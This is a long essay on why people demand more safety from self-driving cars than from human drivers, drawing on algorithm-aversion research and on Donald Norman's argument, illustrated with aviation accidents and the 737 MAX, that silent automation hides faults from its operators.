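People who rated themselves as safer drivers also wanted self-driving cars to be safer. In the first study, the odds of accepting a car that was 10% safer than average were about a tenth as high among people who thought they drove more safely than that as among other people. For a car 90% safer, the odds were about a quarter as high. Shariff and colleagues found that this self-rating predicted acceptance better than age or gender did.

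But the self-rating may not cause the demand. Participants answered both questions on similar sliders, one after the other, and someone who tends to push sliders to the right would give high answers to both. The third study tested for a causal effect by telling about half of its 1,925 participants about the better-than-average effect, with driving safety as one of the examples. Those who were told rated themselves at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the rest. They also demanded less of human drivers, but not detectably less of self-driving cars.

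The one short lesson changed what people wanted from a human driver, so its weakness can't be the whole reason it didn't change what they wanted from a car. People's opinion of their own driving probably affects how they choose between driving and being driven, but it does not seem to be the main reason they ask more of machines.

Other research gives self-ratings a larger role. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (Rafe and Das, 2026) describes a nationally representative study by Agarwal and De Freitas (2024), which found that people prefer less automation for themselves than for others. People judged the cars' abilities the same way in both cases, so the difference came from how they rated their own driving.

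Telling people how badly others drive would probably not help much either. Using a Pew survey of Americans, Rafe and Das found that people who saw more dangerous driving around them rated AI's driving slightly higher relative to human driving. But the same people were less enthusiastic about AI in general, which was associated with a lower opinion of its driving, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

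### Why equal safety may not be enough

A passenger who demands more of a self-driving car than of an equally safe taxi driver may doubt the car's stated safety figure, a reason that has little to do with bias. Suppose she hears that the car is 50% safer than the average driver, but thinks there is only an 80% chance that this is true and a 20% chance that the car is twice as dangerous as average. Where an average driver would have 10 accidents, she should expect the car to have 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8. For her the car is only 20% safer, so she is right to ask for a better figure than she would from a driver whose record she believed.

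Survey participants were supposed to take the safety level as given, but they may not have. Some may also have considered more than safety. Shariff and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer a human driver for other reasons, and cite research showing that people trust an algorithm less when they feel they have less control over its decisions.

People may also ask more of machines because of betrayal aversion, a bias that makes them react especially strongly to harm from something meant to protect them. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments by Koehler and Gershoff (2003) in which participants awarded larger punitive damages when a smoke alarm caused a fire than when a refrigerator did. Participants also preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing to one with a 1% chance of failing and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Among 10,000 people, the vaccine they chose would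 leave 200 unprotected, while the other would leave 100 unprotected and harm one.

Companies that promote driverless cars as a way to save lives invite the same reaction when a car kills somebody, so Shariff and colleagues suggest that they talk less about safety and more about convenience. That might sell more rides, but it would not give people better reason to trust the cars.

### What happens after a machine makes a mistake

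Algorithm aversion means preferring a human to an algorithm that performs as well or better. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether seeing an algorithm make mistakes causes it, in five experiments with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people played a university admissions officer and used real applications to predict how well business students had done, as a percentile of their class. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

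Before the main task, some participants saw the model's results on 15 students, some saw their own, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus, $1 for each of 10 predictions that came within five percentiles of the truth.

The model was more accurate in every experiment. People's errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and 90 to 97% larger when they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Even so, participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. This was true even of people who had seen the model beat the human, although in one of the four experiments with this comparison, the difference could have been due to chance.

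Confidence in the model also fell more consistently than confidence in people. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among participants who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Seeing their own errors, which were larger than the model's, did not significantly reduce participants' confidence in themselves. In the experiment where the human forecaster was another person, confidence in that person did fall.

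Some of this loss of confidence was reasonable. The researchers had told participants that the model was sophisticated, and those who had not seen its results trusted it more than themselves, but it was wrong by about 23 percentiles on average. Yet participants who watched the model do better than the human ended up about equally confident in both, and most of them bet on the human. Choosing the model would have earned people in the first experiment only 40 cents more on average.

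*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. This fits Batur and Pendyala's finding that most Americans want to be able to take control of a driverless car. However, a passenger who intervenes badly could cause a crash.

People could react more or less strongly to driverless cars than to the statistical model in these experiments. Most people hear about the cars' mistakes in the news, without seeing human drivers' record for comparison, which should increase aversion. But the model was visibly wrong about nearly every student, while most driverless taxi rides pass without an obvious error, so regular passengers might gain confidence instead.

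Initial expectations also matter. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) gives two possible reasons for the loss of confidence: people expect too much accuracy from algorithms, and they doubt that algorithms can learn from mistakes. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan had earlier advised companies to present autonomous vehicles "as being perfected, not as being perfect", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Driving Cars Face Psychological Speed Bumps*. That description is honest only if the faults are being fixed, which can be hard to establish. After Waymo's school bus recall, for example, the federal regulator opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked.

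### Who gets the blame after a crash

Not all experiments on blame find that people are harder on machines. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) described hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a backup driver, either of which could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine shared the car and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

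In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) compared how much people blamed an automated vehicle and a human driver for a mistake in the same situation. Participants blamed both less when the situation was harder, but they blamed the automated vehicle more overall.

The two results may differ because of who else could be blamed. In a shared car, a person was supposed to be watching the road and failed to act. A driverless taxi has no such person, so Franklin and colleagues' result is probably the better guide to robotaxis. Awad and colleagues' result applies more to cars with driver assistance, where people may blame an inattentive driver and overlook a fault in the system, which would put too little pressure on the manufacturer.

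People may also find it easier to excuse harm when a machine makes the decision. *Understanding Users’ Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, a literature review, describes an experiment by Gill in which participants considered harm to a pedestrian more acceptable when they were riding in an autonomous vehicle than when they were driving an ordinary car. Gill found that they shifted responsibility from themselves to the vehicle.

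Blame and trust are also different judgements. A person can hold the human driver responsible for a crash and still decide never to ride in that kind of car.

### When people prefer the algorithm

In some experiments, people trust algorithms more than they trust other people. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 participants to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice and let them change their guess. The advice, 163 pounds, was the average of other people's guesses and only one pound too low. The researchers told some participants that it came from other people and told others that it came from an algorithm.

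The researchers measured how far each person moved toward the advice. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored it, and 1 means that the person adopted it completely. The formula is:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Participants gave advice an average weight of 0.45 when it came from the algorithm and 0.30 when it came from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would therefore move to 152 on the algorithm's advice but only to 149 on other people's. Participants also gave more weight to algorithms when predicting the popularity of songs and whom someone would find attractive. When Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict the results, the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

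These findings are compatible with those of Dietvorst and colleagues. Logg and colleagues point out that in those earlier experiments, participants who had seen no results chose the model more often than the human. People can start with a favourable view of algorithms and lose it after seeing errors.

The preference for algorithms also weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who make forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than other people did, and were less accurate as a result. Both findings suggest that people will be reluctant to let an algorithm drive, because a driverless car replaces their own judgement and most drivers consider themselves experienced.

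But neither finding explains why most Americans would rather take a taxi with a human driver than a driverless one, since the passenger isn't driving in either case. The danger of riding in a car may matter more, because a bad guess about someone's weight hurts nobody. People can also ignore advice, while a passenger cannot choose which of a driverless car's decisions to accept.

### The conditions that favour aversion

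Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) reviewed 440 comparisons with 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI. Responses to AI were about a fifth of a standard deviation less favourable than responses to the alternative (Cohen's d = −0.21). A randomly chosen response to AI would therefore be less favourable than a randomly chosen response to the alternative about 56% of the time. The size of the effect varied widely between settings.

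The other review, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), explains these differences by whether people think the AI is more capable than a human and whether they think the task requires attention to them as individuals. It covers more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable and that the task doesn't require personal attention. For example, people preferred AI for predicting a product's sales.

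Taxi passengers need little personal treatment, because nearly all of them want to arrive quickly and unhurt. If the theory is right, people must be averse to driverless cars mainly because they doubt the cars' ability. Polls support this, since very few Americans think a driverless car is currently safer than one driven by a person.

There is some evidence from medicine that a better record can overcome aversion to AI. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge reported that patients prefer human doctors to AI. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) reanalysed their data in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* and found that this was true only when the doctor and the AI had performed equally well in the past. Patients clearly preferred the AI when they knew it had done better.

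Shariff and colleagues likewise found that people prefer a human driver when safety is equal, and that more people accept a self-driving car as its safety rises. Both sets of results suggest that people start out favoring humans but will accept a machine if it performs enough better. The patients, however, had a simple comparison and apparently believed it. People deciding about a driverless car have to judge a company's statistics, and even specialists disagree about the limits of those statistics.

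*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists other conditions that make aversion more likely: visible mistakes, subjective tasks, high-risk decisions and algorithms that people find hard to understand. Driving is not especially subjective, but the other three apply to driverless cars. Passengers in a driverless taxi also have little control, which is one of the main causes of aversion in a 2020 review by Burton and colleagues.

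### What people say and what they do

Nearly all the evidence on how much safety people demand comes from hypothetical choices, which Shariff and colleagues call a notable limitation. In their third study, for example, participants wanted a human driver who was safer than 68% of drivers. About two thirds of drivers would fail that test. Professional drivers may be better than average, but people get into taxis every day without checking the driver's accident record. People ask for a lot of safety when they can set it on a slider without giving anything up in return.

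Even very large surveys of intentions have a similar weakness. Saravanos (2026), in *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, analysed answers from 18,603 drivers in 17 countries about cars that drive themselves under some conditions but need a person ready to take over. People who expected such a car to be useful and enjoyable, and who thought others would approve, were more likely to say they would use one. Participants had only read a description of the car, and the same questionnaire measured both their beliefs and their intentions. The results show which opinions go together, but not who would buy the car or use its self-driving system.

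Experiments with real money come closer to showing how people behave. Participants in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues lost earnings when they bet against the model, but they risked at most a few dollars and no injury. People who ignore a 40-cent loss might still think carefully about a choice that could kill them. The danger could equally make them more averse to the model, and the experiments do not show which effect would occur.

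Everyday behaviour can differ greatly from what such experiments suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues introduced algorithm aversion with the example of a driver who loses confidence in a satellite navigation system after it picks a slow route. But Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) note that over a billion people use Google Maps, which must have sent many of them into traffic. The same people may still refuse an algorithm's medical advice. A wrong turn wastes a few minutes and the driver can ignore the next instruction, so the popularity of navigation apps is a poor guide to how people will treat driverless cars.

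Nervous passengers may also become comfortable quickly once they have ridden in a driverless car. Shariff and colleagues mention many anecdotes of this, including some passengers who became too trusting. But the first people to try a new service are usually the least worried, so their reactions may not be typical. Surveys probably overstate how many people would refuse a ride that was cheap, convenient and already familiar to their friends, but no study described here tracked the same people from survey to ride.

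Survey answers are a better guide to political decisions than to personal choices. A city council can refuse a permit for driverless taxis because a poll shows opposition, even if some of the people who oppose the taxis would still ride in them.

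## What human crews tell each other and silent automation does not

An autopilot can correct for a growing fault so smoothly that nobody in the cockpit knows about it until the autopilot can correct no further. This gives pilots a reason to be wary of automation even if they feel no dread and don't have a high opinion of their own flying. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman based an argument on this problem in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989, published 1990).

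Norman thought a lack of feedback caused the many industrial accidents that critics at the time blamed on "overautomation". Feedback is the information a system gives people about its state and actions while it works. He based his case on three aviation incidents, including one in which a person rather than an automated system was flying.

### An engine failure over the Pacific

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 with 274 people on board was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine lost power. The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right, and the autopilot held it level by turning the control wheel to the left. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the aircraft rolled over and fell to 9,500 feet before the captain regained control. The captain landed in San Francisco with the aircraft badly damaged and two people seriously injured.

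The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States, found that the crew saw early on that the engine was not responding and had more than three minutes to prevent the dive (*China Airlines Boeing 747-SP, N4522V*, 1986). This contradicts Norman's account, in which the crew did not have enough time to find the cause and act.

The autopilot therefore masked how close the aircraft was to going out of control, not the engine failure itself. It could move the wing panels that roll an aircraft, but not the rudder, which pilots learn to use against uneven thrust. At first it needed to turn the control wheel only 6 to 10 degrees to the left. By the time the captain switched it off, 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the trouble began, the wheel was almost 23 degrees to the left and the aircraft had rolled more than 45 degrees to the right.

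For most of that time the flight instruments gave little warning, because the wings were level or nearly level and the heading drifted only about 4 degrees in three minutes. Only the falling airspeed and the wheel showed that things were getting worse. The captain did not have his hands on the wheel and did not normally look at it. He was watching the airspeed indicator so closely that he also missed the roll when it finally appeared on the instrument next to it.

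The NTSB blamed the accident mainly on the captain's distraction and his failure to watch his instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. Both the NTSB and Norman thought the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control. The NTSB thought the captain should have switched it off at the first sign of engine trouble, as his training manual recommended, because he would then have felt the growing pull. Norman instead wanted an autopilot that reported how much it was correcting.

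A message that the wheel had passed 15 degrees would have given the captain the one fact he was missing. He might still have missed the message, since he was already overlooking an instrument in front of him. Silence did not make the accident inevitable, because crews on two earlier flights had dealt with a power loss in the same engine and flown on safely.

### A fuel leak that the autopilot corrected

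Norman's next case comes from a report that an airline captain voluntarily sent to NASA in 1987. The flight engineer of a three-engined airliner was feeding all the engines from the tank in the aircraft's body, but saw the fuel level falling in the right wing tank. He mentioned it without knowing what it meant. The captain sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window, and then noticed that the control wheel was tilted to the right.

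When the first officer disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll. Fuel was streaming from the right wing, and the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance. In *Coffee Cups in the Cockpit* (1992), Norman adds that the aircraft flew so badly that the captain thought they might lose it. The crew dumped fuel from the left wing to restore the balance and made an emergency landing.

Any of the three could in principle have spotted the leak earlier, because this kind of autopilot turns the pilots' own control wheel. Norman and his colleagues recreated the leak in a NASA simulator to see whether pilots would notice. The scientist playing the flight engineer deliberately kept quiet. Neither pilot noticed the wheel turning further and further to the right, even though a chart clipped to it was tilting too. Norman could see the drift from the seat behind, but he was looking for it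 and had nothing else to do.

This was one informal run with a single crew, but it is still good evidence that being able to see a fact is not as good as being told it.

### The control loop

A control loop keeps an aircraft level by repeatedly comparing its actual state with the desired one and correcting the difference. A pilot flying by hand does both herself, so she can feel a correction grow. When she turns on the autopilot, it takes over both jobs and she is "out of the loop".

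A simple model shows why this hides a fault. Let d be the correction that the fault requires and U the largest correction the autopilot can make. The part of the fault that still affects the aircraft's path is:

uncorrected part = 0 while d ≤ U, and d − U afterwards

Suppose a fuel leak requires one more degree of wheel every minute, and the autopilot can turn the wheel by up to 20 degrees.

| Minutes since the leak began | Wheel needed | Wheel applied by the autopilot | Left uncorrected |
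|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5° | 5° | 0° |
| 15 | 15° | 15° | 0° |
| 20 | 20° | 20° | 0° |
| 23 | 23° | 20° | 3° |

Someone watching the wheel could see the trend within the first few minutes, well before the wings show anything wrong at 20 minutes. A real autopilot leaves some small errors uncorrected, and turbulence makes both signals harder to read, but the trend is still visible earlier in the wheel.

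Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already described the same effect in factories and power plants. She wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure until it is beyond control, so automatic systems should "fail obviously". She also showed why a late warning may not help much. People who ran a plant by hand often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly lacks that feel, and his manual skills have faded because the automation normally does the work. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so he also needs more skill than he would for routine operation.

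### The captain who did not answer

Norman's remaining case matters most to his argument because no automation was involved. On the night of 17 June 1979, a captain was flying a small commuter aircraft toward Hyannis, on Cape Cod, in fog. The first officer testified that he made seven routine calls on the way down, the last when they were 100 feet below the height at which they should have given up the landing. The captain answered none of them, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. The aircraft hit trees about a mile and a half from the runway. The captain died, and the other nine people on board were hurt.

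The captain was also president of the airline and had recently hired the first officer. The captain rarely answered calls and often flew low, so neither his silence nor the low approach seemed unusual.

Norman thought the captain might have died of a heart attack before the crash. According to the Aviation Safety Network, the NTSB could not determine why the crew failed to react, but believed that the captain's "degraded physiological condition" had seriously impaired him. He may have been exhausted, since he had reported for duty at 8:45 that morning, 14 hours before the crash, and was visibly upset when he learned of extra flights that evening. Norman's point holds in either case, because the first officer could not tell whether the captain was unable to answer or just did not feel like answering.

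United Airlines had tested how quickly crews notice such a failure. Captains in a simulator pretended to become incapacitated during an approach, without making it obvious. In 25% of cases the aircraft hit the ground. The other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem, and first officers were reluctant to take control. The result shows that people are slow to detect a failing pilot, but Norman cites no comparison between talkative and quiet captains, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from silence.

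If silence can hide a failure when a person is flying, automation cannot fully explain the other two cases. But the Cape Cod crash does not isolate the effect of silence either, because the first officer did speak and could have taken control when nobody answered. The NTSB also blamed poor crew coordination. A first officer with more standing might have taken control and prevented the crash.

### Handing control to an autopilot or a colleague

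Norman compares a captain who turns on the autopilot with one who asks the first officer to fly by hand. In both cases, the flying has become automatic as far as the captain is concerned.

Suppose fuel starts leaking from one wing. The autopilot turns the wheel a little further every minute, and the captain finds out only if she happens to look. If the first officer were flying instead, he would probably say that he keeps having to correct more and wonder aloud why. Even if he didn't know the cause, his remark would prompt the captain to look around and the flight engineer to check the gauges, and one of them would probably find the leak. In the real incident, the flight engineer's puzzled comment about a fuel gauge had the same effect.

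The comparison assumes a good first officer, which many human crews lack. An NTSB safety study of 37 airline accidents caused by crews found inadequate monitoring or challenging in 84%. Norman planned a formal experiment on the two situations, but his 1989 argument relies on a prediction of what the first officer would say. That prediction is plausible for an experienced crew on good terms, but much less so for the crew at Cape Cod.

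Norman thought the autopilots of his day were at an awkward intermediate level, capable enough to take over the flying but not to handle every abnormal situation or keep people informed about it. He concluded that designers should make automation either simpler or more intelligent, not that pilots should go back to flying by hand. He thought designers left out feedback partly because the autopilot does not need it. An engineer asked for a device that keeps the wings level can meet that requirement without giving the crew any feedback.

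He also admitted that the remedy was hard. Any competent programmer could write a monitor for the position of the control wheel, but the next accident would involve a different system and anomaly. Nobody knew how to build a machine that would recognise trouble in general and report it at a useful moment.

### Teaching crews to speak up

After a NASA conference in 1979, American airlines began training crews to communicate better. The courses, now called crew resource management, teach pilots to use the knowledge of everyone in the cockpit. Junior pilots learn to question what is happening, and captains learn to invite questions and to share out the work.

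A 1972 accident helped shape this thinking. An airliner was circling over the Florida Everglades while its crew investigated a landing-gear light that hadn't come on. Somebody probably bumped the control wheel, which disconnected the part of the autopilot that held the altitude. The autopilot beeped, and the cockpit recorder picked it up, but apparently none of the crew heard it. They were all working on the light, and the aircraft slowly descended into the ground. Pilots now learn that one person must keep flying the aircraft while another deals with the fault.

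United also introduced a "two-communication" rule for captains who do not answer. Under this rule, a pilot should suspect incapacitation when a colleague fails to respond properly to two spoken messages, or to one message about a serious deviation from the planned flight. Most airlines' crews had adopted the rule by the time Pope described it in *Order in the Cockpit* (1988).

The rule works much better if captains normally answer. If a healthy captain misses one call in 20, and the misses are independent, he would miss two in a row only once in 400 times, so two silences are a strong sign that something is wrong. A healthy captain who ignores nine calls out of ten would miss two in a row 81% of the time, and the first officer would learn almost nothing from his silence. Missed calls are not fully independent, since a busy captain may miss several, but the difference is still large. A machine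 that never reports anything has the same drawback, because people can't tell from its silence whether something is wrong.

Pope also quotes NASA research from 1981 that found fewer errors among crews who shared more observations about the flight and among crews who more often acknowledged each other's messages. These are correlations, and good crews may both talk more and fly better. A crew in difficulty may also have less time to talk.

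Training courses cannot remove the risk of offending a superior. Besco (1990), in *Subtle Incapacitation Of Pilots*, argues that first officers will stop offering advice unless the airline protects them. American Airlines' manual let captains ignore a first officer's advice but made the first officer responsible for always giving it, so a captain could not order him to be quiet.

Some evidence suggests that training reduces the danger seen in United's simulator test. The *Manual of Civil Aviation Medicine* says training can virtually eliminate the risk from an incapacitated pilot when a flight has more than one pilot. It cites a 1984 study by a British airline's medical director that covered more than 1,300 simulated cases of subtle incapacitation. The risk is low partly because a second trained pilot has working controls within reach.

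### Automation surprises and common ground

As cockpits became more computerised, pilots increasingly had trouble with automation that changed what it was doing without their noticing. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) uses surveys, incident reports and simulator studies to describe these "automation surprises". In a typical surprise, a pilot believes he has told the automation to level off at a certain altitude, and discovers his mistake when the aircraft flies through that altitude.

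Woods and Sarter found that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, the pilots do not fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Pilots usually discovered the problem from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the display of the automation's current setting, or "mode". This can leave too little time to recover. One pilot told them that changes could creep in "unless you stare at it".

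*In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) cites the Korean Air Lines 747 that a Soviet fighter shot down in 1983 after the airliner strayed far off its route. The pilots had probably failed to recognise that the autopilot was still holding a fixed heading and had not switched to following the navigation system. Immanuel Barshi, who studies pilots and controllers at NASA, describes pilots who supervise automation as "on the loop". This role is harder than flying or sleeping, because the supervisor has nothing to do until he suddenly has to take full control.

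Better feedback would address only one of the three conditions. *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), a report by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, opens with a 1994 crash at Nagoya, Japan, in which 264 people died after the crew and the autopilot took conflicting actions. Learmount, an aviation journalist, noted the report's finding that pilots too often had a limited understanding of what their automation could do. Displaying the name of a mode does little to help pilots who do not know what that mode means.

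Gary Klein and colleagues (2004), who studied what automation would need to work as a team member, used the idea of common ground. Common ground is the knowledge and assumptions that partners share, and know they share, which let each predict what the others will do. Partners have to maintain it constantly. When a first officer mentions that he is correcting more and more, he updates the captain's understanding of the flight, and by replying she lets him know she heard. If neither speaks, each can go on assuming that the other knows.

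Common ground explains why a larger display may not be enough. A colleague chooses what to mention according to what the captain already knows and how busy she is, but a display usually shows the same thing whether or not she has noticed it. It also cannot register whether she has understood unless the designers let her respond.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), Sidney Dekker and David Woods treat the crashes as the modern example of automation that has great authority, gives little feedback and acts on a false picture of the world.

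The 737 MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS. When a sensor showed the nose pointing too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on only one sensor at a time. In both crashes that sensor gave a false reading, so MCAS pushed the nose down on an aircraft that was flying normally. If the pilots countered it, MCAS could start again five seconds later, and it kept doing so as long as the false reading continued.

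The crew of the first aircraft, Lion Air flight 610, did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals and training. An alert meant to show when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed did not work on about 80% of the 737 MAX fleet.

The crew of the second aircraft, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, knew more, because Boeing had issued instructions after the first crash. They switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, as instructed, but could not turn the backup wheel by hand against the force of the air at that speed. When they switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. American and French investigators later complained that Ethiopia's official report paid too little attention to the crew's role, including their failure to reduce the thrust.

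The pilots received many warnings but almost no information about what was causing the dive. The false reading that triggered MCAS also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude. A 2019 NTSB review found that Boeing had tested how pilots would respond to a mistaken MCAS movement without including the other alarms that a faulty sensor would cause.

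People also failed to pass on information. According to Indonesia's official report, a different crew met the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. Their written record did not mention the switches or the shaking control column, so the next crew could not learn from their experience.

Boeing's repair suggests that silence was not the largest part of the problem with MCAS. The corrected software compares two sensors, acts only once per event, and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. These changes mostly make MCAS less likely to be wrong and less powerful when it is. Barshi argues that designers should at least make automation communicate, since they cannot foresee every way it could be wrong. That is sensible for faults that develop over minutes, like the fuel leak, but in a steep dive close to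 the ground, even a clear message might come too late.

### Falling accident rates and too many alarms

The obvious objection to Norman is that accident rates fell as quiet automation spread. He agreed that they did and that automation usually got the credit. He even thought that isolating crews from the details of flying helped by reducing their workload and the scope for human error.

But the falling accident rate is a comparison between automated aircraft and older ones, so it does not show whether the same automation would be safer still if it reported more. For example, older aircraft might have ten accidents over some distance and automated ones three, one of which a timely report would have prevented. Automation would then be a great improvement, but its silence would still cause a third of the remaining accidents. Woods and Sarter add that skilled crews usually catch the problems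 that poor feedback creates, so the good record is partly due to people working around the design.

The accident record limits what follows from Norman's cases, because a measured crash rate already includes any crashes that silence helped to cause. Waymo's cars, for example, have a low rate of injury crashes despite whatever they fail to tell passengers. A passenger who adds the danger of silence to that rate counts that danger twice, unless her trip is unlike the ones in the record.

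A more practical objection is that extra messages can make crews perform worse. Norman called the overuse of alarms a good example of how not to inform people, and Bainbridge warned that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse operators. Suppose a dangerous fuel imbalance occurs on one flight in 10,000, and an alarm detects every case but also goes off by mistake on 1% of flights. Over 10,000 flights it will sound about 101 times, and only one of those alarms will be real. A crew that learns to ignore the alarm is behaving reasonably, but it will also ignore the real one.

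A less sensitive alarm would give fewer false warnings but delay the real one. Woods and Sarter therefore prefer feedback that grows in stages as the automation approaches its limits, much as a colleague's tone changes from a casual remark to a warning. They also praise the moving map, which shows pilots at a glance where the aircraft is going without interrupting them. They did not claim to have solved the general problem, and a badly designed system of staged feedback could give too many messages or give them too late. In 2024 Barshi was still asking for clear indications of what automation is doing and is about to do.

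The evidence supports better-chosen feedback, which may mean fewer messages. It does not support having the machine announce everything it does.

### What a pilot needs and what a passenger wants

A pilot needs feedback because she may have to act on it, so its value depends on whether it reaches her in time and helps her do the right thing. A passenger in a driverless taxi can usually do little more than ask the car to stop or call the company. Telling her that the car is having trouble with a construction site may reassure or alarm her, but it will seldom prevent a crash. Experiments can show whether such explanations do reassure people.

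Norman accepted that equipment able to handle every possible situation would need neither an operator nor feedback. No driverless car is that capable, but a driverless taxi does not rely on its passenger to take over. His argument is therefore a much stronger reason to inform the company's remote staff, or a police officer trying to redirect the car, than to inform the passenger.

Norman's *Problem of Automation* (1990) applies directly to Level 2 cars, whose drivers must stay ready to take the wheel. In a note on his web page for the essay, written 15 years after publication, Norman said that it was still relevant as automation moved into cars. Some cars now use steering-wheel sensors or cameras to check that the driver is paying attention. These help keep the driver's eyes on the road, but they do not show how close the car is to its limits.

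Silence can also lead to too much trust. The China Airlines captain relied on his autopilot for more than three minutes because it seemed to be keeping the plane under control. A driver whose car has steered silently for months may also rely on it too much. Distrust is more likely after a visible mistake or a sudden swerve.

The passenger's wish for reassurance is harder to separate from the pilot's need for feedback if the passenger can take control, as most Americans in Batur and Pendyala's survey wanted. A passenger who has been reading for 20 minutes would then face the problem Bainbridge described, having to take over at the worst moment without knowing what is happening on the road and perhaps with little recent practice. A steering wheel might make her feel safer while making the ride more dangerous. A button that makes the car pull over would be much easier for her to use, though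 somebody would still have to make sure that the car could find a safe place to stop.

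## Whether people understand human pilots better than machines

Airline passengers rarely speak to the pilot. They may hear a greeting and a warning about turbulence, but nobody tells them that an engine is losing power or that the approach looks too fast. Norman's talkative first officer reports such problems to the captain, not to the passengers. Passengers still trust human pilots more than autopilots, so their trust must come from something other than what the pilot tells them. They may feel that they already know how a pilot thinks.

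### The argument from shared reasoning

Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don’t Know How It Works*, an essay reprinted from The Conversation, argues that trust depends on being able to anticipate what others will do. People can mostly anticipate each other because they share the same human experience, and they do not share it with AI. Applied to pilots, the argument has five steps:

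1. No test or safety record covers every situation, so anyone who trusts a pilot has to predict what the pilot would do in a new one.
2. People predict this by imagining the pilot's reasons. A passenger who pictures a fire on board imagines wanting to land quickly, and expects the pilot to want the same.
3. The method works because pilots see and hear much as passengers do, have similar aims and are afraid of dying.
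4. Machines lack these things, and their errors fall in places that people do not expect.
5. The same test record therefore supports less confidence in a machine than in a person.

Pilot licensing shows how much people take for granted about other people. An American who wants a private pilot's licence must pass a "checkride" with an examiner. According to Epic Flight Academy's *What is a checkride for pilots?*, the flight usually lasts 1.5 to 2.5 hours, and the whole test, including an oral exam, takes 3 to 6. The new pilot may then carry passengers and will have to deal with emergencies that the examiner never saw them handle.

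Pilots' training and experience are evidence too, along with the checkride. AOPA's *Taking the practical test*, a guide from an American pilots' association, explains that applicants must complete the required training hours and get an instructor's recommendation before the checkride. Airline pilots in the United States need far more experience, generally 1,500 hours of flying. That is still far less than the record of Waymo's cars, whose 271.3 million miles would take about 11 million hours at 25 miles an hour.

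Examiners need so little evidence because they already know a lot about people. *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)* (2020) notes that a learner driver must also show a birth certificate. Being a 16-year-old human is a proxy for being able to cope with ambiguity, think about consequences and slow down when unsure. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that licensing covers judgement indirectly, through a minimum age, supervised instruction and a short observation, and that no equivalent test exists for machines.

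*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) lists things that examiners assume about pilots without checking. A pilot knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, and may recognise an unfamiliar sound as bad. She would also notice if a wing came off, whereas software would detect only the resulting instability unless its designers had planned for a missing wing. Even a written exam is weaker evidence of competence for software, which can store the answers without being able to apply them.

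A World Economic Forum article (2018) concludes that driving tests should be more rigorous for self-driving cars than for people, because a car has no instinct or self-preservation to fall back on. But *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues, 2026) suggests that familiar routines such as driving exams may build more trust than technical checklists. People could overtrust a car because it had passed a test that works only for humans.

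### How well people understand human decisions

People understand experts' decisions less well than they think, at least in medicine. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports five experiments with 2,699 participants. In one, people rated how well they understood how a doctor or an algorithm checks skin for cancer, tried to explain the process, and then rated their understanding again. Ratings fell for both, but fell more for the doctor, so people had overestimated their understanding of the doctor more than their understanding of the algorithm.

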